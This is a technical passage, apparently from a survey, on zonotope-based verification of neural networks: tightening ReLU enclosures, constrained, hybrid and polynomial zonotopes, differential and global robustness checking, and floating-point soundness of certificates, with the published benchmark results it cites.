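If both ReLUs in the example have the same slope s ≤ 1/2, the sum ranges over [−2s, 4 − 2s]. The best upper bound is 3, at s = 1/2, and the best lower bound is 0, at s = 0. No single slope gives both, but running the analysis once with each slope and combining the best bounds gives [0, 3].

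Sometimes an intermediate slope gives the best bound. Suppose a skip connection makes the margin y₁ + y₂ − 0.5ε₁ + 0.2. With slope s, its lower bound is 0.2 − |2s − 0.5|. Slopes 0 and 1/2 both give −0.3, while slope 1/4 gives 0.2, the margin's true minimum.

In a large network, a program can search for good slopes by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does in backward bound propagation. Every bound along the way is sound, so the search can stop at any time.

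Affine arithmetic can't give the two edges of a strip different slopes, as α-CROWN can, but the lower bound of a single margin uses only one edge of each ReLU's strip. It uses the lower edge if the margin rises with that ReLU's output, and the upper edge if the margin falls. The program can tune s when the bound uses the lower edge and keep s = λ when it uses the upper edge, since no straight line above the ReLU is lower than the one with slope λ. Tuned affine forms can therefore match α-CROWN's bound, given the same l and u for every ReLU.

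Tuning the slopes takes much less computation in the backward direction, however. Once l and u are known, α-CROWN carries only one row of coefficients per margin back through the network. For the digit classifier with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, this takes about 1.65 million multiplications per step, compared with at least 1.3 billion for an affine pass if every pixel varies. In either direction, each rival class needs its own slopes.

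### Cutting the strip down to a triangle

A ReLU's output y is never negative and never smaller than its input x. The minimal-area form y = λx + μ + με′ ignores both facts. A constrained zonotope adds them as conditions on the noise symbols. If x has centre c and coefficients gⱼ, the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x become

λ(c + Σ gⱼεⱼ) + μ + με′ ≥ 0
(λ − 1)(c + Σ gⱼεⱼ) + μ + με′ ≥ 0.

The two conditions are linear inequalities in the noise symbols, and together they cut the strip down to the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph. The strip is a parallelogram with corners at (l, λl), (l, 0), (u, λu) and (u, u). The conditions remove the part below the graph, leaving the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle has the same upper edge as the strip, from (l, 0) to (u, u).

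For the first ReLU of the example, y₁ = 0.5(1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃), and the conditions are

1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ ≥ 0
1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + ε₃ ≥ 0.

Affine arithmetic reaches the lower bound of −1 for the sum when ε₁, ε₃ and ε₄ all equal −1. But y₁ ≥ 0 would then require ε₂ ≥ 1, and y₂ ≥ 0 would require ε₂ ≤ −1. No ε₂ satisfies both, so the constraints raise the lower bound to 0. They leave the upper bound at 3.

Linear layers stay exact, because they change the affine forms but not the constraints on the noise symbols. Finding a range becomes harder, because the best bound requires a linear program with one variable per noise symbol and two constraints per unstable ReLU. Adding up the absolute values of the coefficients still gives a sound bound, but it ignores the constraints.

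*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) uses a dual estimate instead of linear programming solvers, which scale poorly to larger networks. In the example, y₁ + y₂ cannot be negative, so subtracting p(y₁ + y₂) for some p ≥ 0 cannot increase the sum. Any lower bound of (1 − p)(y₁ + y₂) is therefore also a lower bound of y₁ + y₂. Ordinary affine arithmetic gives −1 for p = 0, −0.5 for p = 1/2, 0 for p = 1 and −3 for p = 2. All four bounds are sound, and p = 1 gives the best one.

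In general, suppose the quantity has centre c and coefficients aⱼ, and constraint k requires bₖ + Σⱼ Aₖⱼεⱼ ≥ 0. Any multipliers pₖ ≥ 0 give the lower bound

c − Σₖ pₖbₖ − Σⱼ |aⱼ − Σₖ pₖAₖⱼ|.

PyRAT improves the multipliers by gradient ascent. With the best multipliers, the estimate equals the result of the linear program. PyRAT can stop earlier if the bound is already good enough.

### A test on quantised networks

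Debbas and colleagues measured the effect of constraints when bounding the quantisation error, the difference between the outputs of the original network and of its low-precision version. They bounded both networks with zonotopes, subtracted the results and solved two linear programs per output. If a solver took more than two seconds, they kept the plain affine bound.

The rival method, DRA-Sym, is part of the verifier QEBVerif and tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. The test used ten ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden neurons each, in 6-, 8- and 10-bit versions, and five radii around a single input. The table shows the average width of the error bounds and the average time, with radii in units of 1/256.

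| Radius | Width, plain | Width, constrained | Width, DRA-Sym | Time, plain | Time, constrained | Time, DRA-Sym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 1 ms | 94 ms | 422 ms |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 1 ms | 170 ms | 485 ms |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 | 3 ms | 413 ms | 611 ms |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 | 1 ms | 541 ms | 641 ms |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 | 3 ms | 691 ms | 660 ms |

At the two smallest radii, constrained zonotopes were tighter and faster than DRA-Sym. From radius 13 on, DRA-Sym was tighter. Plain zonotopes were also tighter than DRA-Sym at the two smallest radii, and on average they were nearly 300 times as fast.

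The advantage at small radii depended on the number of bits. At radius 6, the constrained bounds had width 5.1 for 6-bit networks, compared with 34.3 for DRA-Sym. For 10-bit networks, DRA-Sym's bounds were slightly narrower, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

The constraints narrowed the plain bounds by 36 to 39 percent at every radius, so they did not become less effective on larger regions. But between the smallest and the largest radius, both zonotope bounds grew about 500-fold, while those from DRA-Sym grew only about 50-fold. This is probably because Debbas and colleagues give the two networks separate noise symbols, so errors that both networks share do not cancel in the subtraction. At radius 19, their bounds changed by less than 0.3 percent between 6 and 10 bits, although more bits should make the true error smaller. Sharing only the input symbols did not help and left the average width at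 361. Most of the width must therefore come from the symbols that the activation functions add in each network.

Using up to four constraints for each neuron of the low-precision network, instead of two, narrowed the bounds by less than 1 percent but took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long.

### Better ranges for individual neurons

Tighter bounds l and u on a ReLU's input also improve its enclosure. RefineZono, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues built on DeepZ, computes such bounds with linear and integer programs, then returns to affine forms for the rest of the calculation. An integer program describes each unstable ReLU exactly, using a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. This is feasible in the early layers, where few such variables have accumulated. In later layers, RefineZono uses linear programs that enclose each unstable ReLU in a triangle, and in the last layers it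 uses only affine arithmetic. Singh and colleagues found it significantly more precise than earlier verifiers, but it requires solving two optimisation problems for each refined neuron.

In the running example with the constant 1, an integer program gives a tighter bound than a linear program. Affine arithmetic wrongly treats the second-layer ReLU with input 4.2 − (y₁ + y₂) as unstable, and a linear program with triangles gives the same lower bound on that input, −0.3. An integer program bounds y₁ + y₂ by 4, which raises the lower bound to 0.2. This proves that the ReLU is always on, so it causes no further loss.

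### The single-neuron barrier

The linear program fails here because the triangles describe each ReLU separately. In the example without the constant, both ReLUs have the input 1 when ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = 0, and each triangle allows any output from 1 to 1.5. The triangles therefore allow y₁ + y₂ = 3, but the true sum never exceeds 2.

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a single ReLU's graph. So for given input ranges, no method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex set can give tighter bounds than the linear program that contains all the triangles. This limit, which Hadi Salman and colleagues described in 2019 as a convex relaxation barrier, applies to affine arithmetic, DeepPoly and α-CROWN. Tuning slopes and adding constraints can tighten a program's bounds as far as this limit but no further.

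To get past it, a method must consider several neurons together or treat their on and off states as separate cases. In the example, a single joint constraint is enough:

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + ε₁.

The constraint that the sum is at most 1 + ε₁ holds for every input. The sum is 2ε₁ if both ReLUs are on, ε₁ + ε₂ or ε₁ − ε₂ if only one is on, and 0 if both are off. None of these exceeds 1 + ε₁, because ε₁ and ε₂ lie between −1 and 1. Since ε₁ is at most 1, the constraint lowers the upper bound from 3 to 2, the true maximum. PRIMA, another verifier, computes constraints of this type for small groups of neurons. Useful groups are hard to find, because a layer with 500 unstable ReLUs already contains 124,750 pairs.

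### Pairs of neurons in ZonoDual

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses zonotopes to look at pairs. Its method, ZonoDual, splits a network between layers into short pieces. Each neuron at a split gets two copies, one for the piece on each side. The copies should be equal, but ZonoDual lets them differ and adds their weighted difference to the objective, so that it can minimise each piece separately. The sum of the minima is a sound lower bound for any choice of weights, and gradient ascent improves the weights.

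Earlier methods of this type confined the copies to boxes, which do not capture the dependence between neurons. ZonoDual confines them to the zonotopes from affine arithmetic. Each piece then amounts to verifying a network with a single hidden layer, which is NP-hard in general, so ZonoDual divides the neurons of a layer into pairs. The zonotope of a pair is a polygon, and the minimum can occur only at one of its corners, at a point where its boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin. A program can list all these points quickly.

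In the example, the pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The sum of the ReLU outputs is 2 at the first two corners and 0 at the other two and at the origin, which gives the exact range, [0, 2]. In a large layer, dividing the neurons into pairs still loses the dependence between different pairs. ZonoDual can recover some of that dependence at the end by merging pairs into groups of about 20 neurons and solving an integer program for each group.

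ZonoDual's bounds were tighter than those from the linear program with triangles and took less time to compute. The table below shows the percentage of handwritten digits each method verified and the time per image. BDD+ is the corresponding method with boxes, and β-CROWN combines backward propagation with splitting.

| Network | Radius | CROWN | BDD+ | ZonoDual | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
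| 5 × 100 | 0.026 | 16.0 (1 s) | 19.8 (7 s) | 28.5 (24 s) | 51.0 (159 s) | 69.9 (102 s) |
| 8 × 100 | 0.026 | 18.2 (1 s) | 19.1 (15 s) | 21.8 (19 s) | 42.8 (301 s) | 62.0 (103 s) |
| 5 × 200 | 0.015 | 29.2 (2 s) | 33.2 (8 s) | 41.8 (28 s) | 69.0 (224 s) | 77.4 (86 s) |
| 8 × 200 | 0.015 | 25.9 (6 s) | 27.4 (17 s) | 29.7 (26 s) | 62.4 (395 s) | 73.5 (95 s) |
| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 15.8 (3 s) | 16.6 (6 s) | 52.6 (38 s) | 59.8 (42 s) | 72.7 (7 s) |

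Replacing boxes with zonotopes tripled the share of verified images on the convolutional network but raised it by less than three percentage points on the two deepest networks. PRIMA verified more images than ZonoDual on every network but took longer. β-CROWN verified the most and was faster than both on the convolutional network. ZonoDual could also use splitting, as β-CROWN does, but *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* leaves open whether it could then compete with β-CROWN, which bounds subproblems very quickly and may have to bound millions of them. Integer programs also don't run faster on a GPU.

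### Splitting the problem

Splitting makes any of these methods more precise. If a program can't prove a property for the whole region, it divides the problem into parts and tries to prove the property for each part. If the proof fails for a part, the program divides that part again.

One option is to split the input region. Halving the range of each input divides the example's square into four smaller squares and lowers the affine arithmetic bound on the sum from 3 to 2.5. Halving the ranges again gives 16 squares and a bound of 2.25. Each further round halves the excess but never removes it, because the line z₂ = 0 runs through the corner square that contains ε₁ = ε₂ = 1, however small that square is.

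The other option is to split on a ReLU. The program assumes that the ReLU's input is at least 0 in one part and at most 0 in the other, which makes the ReLU linear in both. The example has four combinations:

- Both on: the sum is 2ε₁, which is at most 2.
- Only the first on: the sum is ε₁ + ε₂, which is at most 2.
- Only the second on: the sum is ε₁ − ε₂, which is at most 2.
- Both off: the sum is 0.

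Four runs give the exact upper bound. In general, the program must also keep each assumption as a constraint on the noise symbols, since the bound for one part could otherwise come from inputs in another part. With enough time, splitting on ReLUs always decides whether a property holds, because a linear program gives the exact answer once every ReLU's state is fixed.

That time can be very long because N unstable ReLUs can require 2ᴺ parts, and halving the range of each of d inputs once creates 2ᵈ parts. Lemesle and colleagues find that input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, but poorly for images, where a program usually has to split many pixels before the bounds improve. Splitting on a ReLU instead can affect many pixels at once.

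The choice of split matters a great deal, and affine forms can guide it because their coefficients show how strongly each symbol affects the output. To split the input region, PyRAT ranks the inputs by coefficient size and range width. To split on a ReLU, it multiplies the coefficient of the symbol that the ReLU added by an estimate of the effect of fixing that ReLU. The estimate leaves out the effect on later ReLUs, some of which may become stable after the split.

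### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores the two cases of a ReLU inside the set itself. Besides ordinary noise symbols, it has binary symbols, which can only be −1 or 1. An unstable ReLU with input x and output y can be written with two numbers p and q between 0 and 1 and one binary symbol b:

x = up + lq
y = up
p ≤ (1 + b)/2
q ≤ (1 − b)/2.

If b = 1, then q must be 0, so y = x and the ReLU is on. If b = −1, then p must be 0, so y = 0 and the ReLU is off. The two cases give exactly the bent graph of the ReLU. If b could take any value between −1 and 1, the only remaining condition would be p + q ≤ 1, and the set would be the triangle again.

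Hybrid zonotopes grow slowly as they pass through a network. In Zhang and Xu (2026), *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, each unstable ReLU adds four ordinary symbols, one binary symbol and three equations. But a set with N binary symbols is a union of up to 2ᴺ constrained zonotopes, and finding a bound requires an integer program, which can take exponential time. Lemesle and colleagues, who also offer hybrid zonotopes in PyRAT, say the method works only for small networks so far.

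We can answer more questions with an exact set than with a single bound. Zhang and Xu study a recurrent network whose output becomes its next input, as in a control loop. They store pairs of starting and later states in one hybrid zonotope. Restricting the starting states gives all states the system can reach from them. Restricting the later states to a chosen target, such as a collision, gives all starting states that lead to it.

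To limit computation, they cap the number of binary symbols. They rank all unstable ReLUs by the area of their triangles, −ul/2, then represent those with the largest areas exactly and use triangles for the rest. Raising the cap never enlarges the set, and the result is exact once the cap is at least the number of unstable ReLUs. They illustrate this with a network of ten hidden neurons. The ranking is only a rule of thumb because it ignores the weights of later layers, so a ReLU with a large triangle may hardly affect the output.

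### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes keep products and powers of noise symbols, so they can enclose a ReLU between two parabolas instead of two straight lines. For an input in [−1, 1], the best parabola, x/2 + x²/2 + 1/16, is off by at most 1/16, compared with 1/4 for the best straight line.

In the example, where the inputs range over [−2, 2], the enclosure becomes

y = x/2 + x²/4 + 1/8 + ε′/8.

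The squares z₁² and z₂² both contain the product ε₁ε₂, but with opposite signs, so it cancels in the sum:

y₁ + y₂ = ε₁ + ε₁²/2 + ε₂²/2 + 1/4 + ε₃/8 + ε₄/8.

This expression ranges over [−0.5, 2.5], which removes half of the excess on each side. But a program that uses only the fact that squares lie between 0 and 1 computes [−1, 2.5]. To get the better lower bound, it must also use the fact that ε₁ + ε₁²/2 is never below −0.5.

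The main difficulty with polynomial zonotopes is finding their range. For an ordinary zonotope this takes only additions, but finding the exact range of a quadratic polynomial over a cube is NP-hard. Programs therefore enclose the polynomial again, which loses some of the precision gained. The number of terms also grows quickly: 784 symbols have 307,720 different squares and pairwise products. Polynomial zonotopes are most attractive for networks with few inputs, or where products arise anyway, as with uncertain weights and attention scores.

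### Comparing two networks

Engineers often prune a network, setting some of its weights to zero to make it smaller, and want to know how much its outputs differ from the original's. Bounding the two networks separately gives a loose bound on this difference, because each ReLU error appears twice, with unrelated symbols.

Athavale and colleagues give an extreme example in which they compare a small network with an identical copy. The network has one unstable ReLU with input in [−1, 1]. The true difference between the two outputs is 0, but the minimal-area enclosure gives each copy a new symbol with coefficient 1/4, so the computed bound on the difference is 0.5 in either direction. Their own enclosure is looser and gives a bound of 1.

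Differential zonotopes, which Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, solve this problem by carrying a third zonotope for the difference itself. Suppose the networks have values x and x̂ before a linear layer, with weights W and Ŵ and biases b and b̂. The new difference is

W(x − x̂) + (W − Ŵ)x̂ + (b − b̂).

The first term passes on the old difference, and the others add the effect of the changed weights and biases. If the networks are identical, the difference remains exactly 0.

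At a ReLU, the program distinguishes nine cases, according to whether the ReLU is on, off or unstable in each of the two networks. In six of them, the new difference needs no new symbol. If both ReLUs are unstable, the difference after them always lies between 0 and the difference before them, so the program replaces a difference D in [−d, d] with D/2 + (d/2)ε′, which still lies in [−d, d].

For example, suppose one network computes ReLU(x) and the other computes ReLU(0.9x), with x in [−1, 1]. The true difference lies in [0, 0.1]. Separate affine forms with a shared input symbol give the bounds [−0.5, 0.55], while the differential zonotope gives [−0.1, 0.1].

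Teuber and colleagues built this method into a tool called VeryDiff, which also splits the input region. They compared it with α,β-CROWN on pruned networks:

| Networks | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle physics | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The speed-up for digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80 percent of its time tightening the bounds of individual neurons. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples for digits (110) than VeryDiff (62). The gain in proofs comes largely from the third zonotope. On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many properties with it as without it.

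In the first two rows, the property to prove was that the two networks' outputs differ by less than a given amount. Bounding this difference is less useful for proving that both networks always choose the same class, and in the experiments it only slowed those proofs. For example, if pruning changes a margin by at most 0.5 and the original margin is 0.1, the new margin could be as low as −0.4, which would change the class.

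The bound becomes useful when restricted to inputs on which the original network is confident. If a class has probability at least p, every other class has at most 1 − p, so each margin is at least ln(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.9 this is 2.2, and a change of 0.5 can no longer reverse the decision. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the same class only where the original network's confidence exceeds a threshold. The particle physics results are for this property.

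### Comparing two inputs

The same idea applies to one network with two inputs. Most robustness proofs cover inputs near one given image. Global robustness instead covers all pairs of nearby inputs in a large region. Inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different classes, so Athavale and colleagues require two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident about one of them. They also propose a weaker version, which applies only if the network is confident about both.

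The calculation has to start with two inputs x and x̂ that both range over [c − r, c + r] and differ by at most δ. Athavale and colleagues write them as

x = c + (r − δ/2)ε₁ + (δ/2)ε₂
x̂ = c + (r − δ/2)ε₁ + (δ/2)ε₃.

The shared symbol ε₁ moves both inputs together, and the private symbols ε₂ and ε₃ move them apart by at most δ. This describes exactly the allowed pairs. Simpler choices would not, because x and x̂ would always be equal if they shared all their symbols, and their forms would allow differences of up to 2r if they shared none.

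The program splits the range of a noise symbol, which leaves the two halves with a small overlap and loses no pairs of inputs. Cutting the input range at a fixed point would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

Their tool, TwoSafe, proved global robustness for networks with up to 500 ReLUs, whereas the earlier method had been limited to 15. The inputs in this table are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and every attempt had a limit of two hours:

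| Network | δ | Confidence above | Confident about one input | Confident about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.8 | no result | proved, 58 s |
| Particle physics, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| Collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| Collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
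| Activity recognition, 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition, 500 ReLUs | 0.01 | 0.9 | no result | proved, 11 s |
| Activity recognition, 500 ReLUs | 0.01 | 0.6 | no result | disproved, 11 s |

The largest network was among the easiest to verify. It recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings, and its training had penalised large weights, which is known to help verification. The collision avoidance network is smaller but has six hidden layers, so errors can build up more. Its input region also covered only part of the possible range. For all three networks, the proofs cover only tiny changes to the input, at most 0.01 on a scale of length 2.

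## Do the bounds hold under computer rounding?

The proofs so far treat every coefficient as an exact real number. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. The verifier rounds the coefficients of its affine forms, which makes its results slightly inexact even for linear layers. The network also rounds when it runs, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the formula in the proofs.

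A verifier can therefore offer two guarantees. Theoretical soundness means that the bounds contain the exact outputs of the ideal network, which calculates with real numbers, even though the verifier itself rounds. Practical soundness means that the bounds contain every output that the deployed network's program can produce. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use these terms in *No Soundness in the Real World* and prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

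### A sum that depends on its order

Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits. Above 2⁵³, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

The second result is correct. Single precision, the 32-bit format that most networks in this section use, keeps only 24 binary digits, so the same thing already happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

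Every neuron computes a sum, often of hundreds of terms. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images the network handles at once. On a GPU, which adds many terms in parallel, the order can change from one run to the next.

### Rounding outwards

The basic way to account for the verifier's own rounding is to replace each number with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. In the first order above, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [0, 2], which contains both the exact sum, 1, and the computed result, 0. In the second order, every step is exact, so the interval is [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but not the 0 that a program gets by adding in the first order.

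Outward rounding therefore always gives sound bounds for the ideal network. It gives sound bounds for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision and the same order of operations, but not in general.

DeepZ applies this idea to affine forms by making every coefficient an interval. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 2, the slope λ is 2/3. Binary floating-point numbers can't represent 2/3 exactly, so DeepZ stores the nearest ones below and above it. It treats μ the same way.

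Singh and colleagues also used a technique that Antoine Miné published in 2004 to cover different rounding modes and orders of addition. Whenever the program adds two intervals, it widens the result by a fraction of each operand's size (2⁻⁵² in double precision) plus the smallest positive number the format can represent. In the second order, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ then gives about [−4, 4] instead of 0, and adding 1 gives about [−3, 5], which contains the 0 that plain outward rounding missed.

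GPUPoly also uses interval coefficients. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, floating-point soundness doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. It also rules out standard matrix multiplication libraries, because the lower and upper bounds need different rounding.

### A symbol for rounding errors

In affine arithmetic, the program can also keep ordinary numbers as coefficients, add up upper bounds on their rounding errors, and make the total the coefficient of a fresh noise symbol. This works because every noise symbol lies between −1 and 1, so an error of δ in its coefficient changes the affine form by at most δ. Kiel describes this method for both linear and nonlinear operations in *YalAA*, a paper on an affine arithmetic library. An unstable ReLU already needs a fresh symbol for its approximation error, so the program can add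 the rounding error bound to that symbol's coefficient.

In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) implemented both interval coefficients and fresh symbols. The drawback of fresh symbols is that adding one for every neuron in every linear layer makes the affine forms grow as fast as they would if every ReLU were unstable.

INTLAB can avoid this growth by storing the rounding error of each affine form as a single extra number, but errors stored this way never cancel. If x has a rounding error of up to ρ, then x − x has a rounding error of up to 2ρ, whereas a shared symbol would cancel in the subtraction.

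Rump and Kashiwagi show how much this can matter with the Hénon map, which repeatedly replaces the pair (x, y) by (1 − 1.057x² + y, 0.3x). They start with an uncertainty of 10⁻⁵ in both values:

- Interval arithmetic gives infinite bounds after 46 steps.
- Affine arithmetic with a separate number for rounding errors gives infinite bounds after 74.
- With fresh symbols, the bounds remain narrow for all 500 steps of the experiment.

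The comparison makes rounding look more important than it is, because INTLAB's first setting also puts the error from squaring x into the separate number. The fresh symbols also accumulate, reaching 2,502 by the end. For a system of 20 linear equations, they raised the number of symbols from 400 to 3,480 and hardly tightened the bounds.

### Who handled rounding first?

Krukowski and colleagues wrote their verifier in C++ with CAPD, a library for rigorous calculations with dynamical systems that handles outward rounding. They say that, to their knowledge, their method is the first to deal with rounding errors and obtain guaranteed bounds.

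The work of Krukowski and colleagues was not the first to account for floating-point rounding. Six years earlier, in a paper they cite, Singh and colleagues had listed floating-point soundness among DeepZ's main features and noted that the rival method Fast-Lin lacked it. Szász and Bánhelyi had also published their rounding-safe affine forms eight months before Krukowski and colleagues published theirs.

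### When the deployed network behaves differently

None of these methods guarantees practical soundness on every machine. Szász and colleagues prove that for some sums, even the widened intervals of DeepZ and RefineZono do not contain the result of adding the same numbers in a different order. The proof uses only sums of fixed numbers, so there are no noise symbols to track, and affine arithmetic reduces to interval arithmetic with slightly wider intervals.

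Szász and colleagues also tested ten verifier configurations on networks they built for this purpose. Every configuration, including DeepZ and RefineZono, certified properties that a deployed network can violate when its precision or order of operations differs from the verifier's. The two zonotope verifiers detected one kind of problem that six other configurations missed, possibly because their intervals are wider, but Szász and colleagues regard this as luck.

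Calculating the bounds in exact arithmetic would not help, since the guarantee would still be about the ideal network, which has no rounding. If the deployed program always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order exactly. Otherwise it has to allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest or largest result is NP-hard.

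But a sound verifier doesn't need the exact extremes. It only needs a bound on them, and classical error analysis provides one. If a neuron multiplies n inputs zⱼ by weights wⱼ and adds the products, the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1)(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

whatever the order of addition. Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2⁻⁵³ in double and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. (The formula leaves out a tiny term for numbers close to zero.) The sum above involves two additions and no multiplications, so the exponent is 2 and the bound is about 4. Every order must then give a result between about −3 and 5.

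For a neuron with 500 inputs, the first factor is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision and 3 × 10⁻⁵ in single precision. In half precision, a 16-bit format, it is 0.28, which is too large to be very useful.

Affine arithmetic could use this formula by giving each neuron a new symbol to cover the network's own rounding. The quantised networks of Debbas and colleagues are a related case, in which a symbol covers the rounding in the activation function.

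### What a guarantee for the deployed network costs

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the formula in a different kind of verifier. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. For an ideal network, a class is certified within distance ε if the margin at the original image exceeds Lε. For the deployed network, Murray's program starts with the computed margin and subtracts three things:

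- a bound on the rounding error at the original image,
- Lε, the most that the exact margin can fall,
- a bound on the rounding error at any other input in the region.

The class is certified if the result is still positive. The program also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

These corrections rarely matter for ordinary networks. Murray searched for errors in the certificates of an earlier verifier that uses exact fractions and has a formally checked proof of correctness. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none for ordinary test images at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. When an adversary could choose the weights, however, up to 7.9 percent of the certificates for test images were demonstrably false. The new program rejected every certificate that the searches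 had refuted.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for networks that run in single precision:

| Task | Ideal network | Deployed network | Deployed, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Clothing | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Colour photos | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| Particle physics | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
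| Characters, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision. Comparing the two runs shows how large the rounding error is at the original image, and the sizes of the neuron values in the second run are used to tighten the bound for the rest of the region.

The network for colour photos has the same architecture as the network for 62 classes of characters, which loses only 1.2 points, so network size does not explain the large loss on colour photos. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input vector. A colour photo has 3,072 values, and the length of its vector is about 200 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the characters.

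In double precision, the guarantee cost no certificates at all. In half precision, the program certified nothing.

### Why interval coefficients lose more

Murray also ran GPUPoly on the five image tasks, with box-shaped regions that fit inside the round ones above. The figures are percentages of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly certified:

| Task | Double precision | Single precision, lenient | Single precision, as shipped |
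|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.1 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Clothing | 49.4 | 17.5 | 0.02 |
| Colour photos | 41.3 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 74.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 54.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

In the lenient version, GPUPoly calculates in double precision and accounts for only part of the network's single-precision rounding, so its results are better than a fully sound version could achieve.

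Murray attributes the losses to GPUPoly's allowance for rounding error in each product, which compounds with the depth and width of the network. This is the wrapping effect in the coefficients. A verifier with interval coefficients multiplies their widths by the absolute values of the weights, just as IBP does with neuron ranges. In the stack of random orthogonal layers with width 100, each layer makes these intervals about 8 times as wide. After ten layers, an initial width of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the error in double precision, grows to 10⁻⁷, which is still harmless. In single precision, where the error is roughly 10⁻⁷, the width grows to 100, although the true coefficients are never larger than 1.

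Murray did not test DeepZ. Its coefficients are intervals too, so it probably has similar losses when it accounts for single-precision rounding. Giving each rounding error its own noise symbol should avoid this compounding, because the errors can then cancel in later layers like any other term.

Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and apply a general program verifier, which follows each floating-point operation. So far, this works only for small networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight such verifiers on 912 questions. In the basic setting, the verifier ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC answered 371 correctly and 121 incorrectly.

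### Checking the rules by machine

Careful rounding can't fix a rule that is itself wrong. Researchers usually prove by hand that a new rule is sound, which takes expertise and can lead to mistakes. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates this step with a tool called ProveSound. The user writes the rules in a small special-purpose language. ProveSound then turns the claim that they are sound for every network into a finite set of logical formulas and passes these to a standard solver.

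The language includes noise symbols, so it can express rules such as DeepZ's. For the minimal-area enclosure, the condition to check is that for any l < 0 < u and any x between them, some e between −1 and 1 satisfies

ReLU(x) = λx + μ + μe.

If someone forgets to shift the centre and writes λx + μe, the equation holds at x = u only if e = 2. The rule is therefore unsound, and the solver can report this case as a counterexample.

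ProveSound checks the mathematical rules separately from the code that implements them, so a rule can pass even if the program contains a bug or rounds in the wrong direction. Similarly, in Murray's work, a proof assistant has checked the theorems, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a formal proof.
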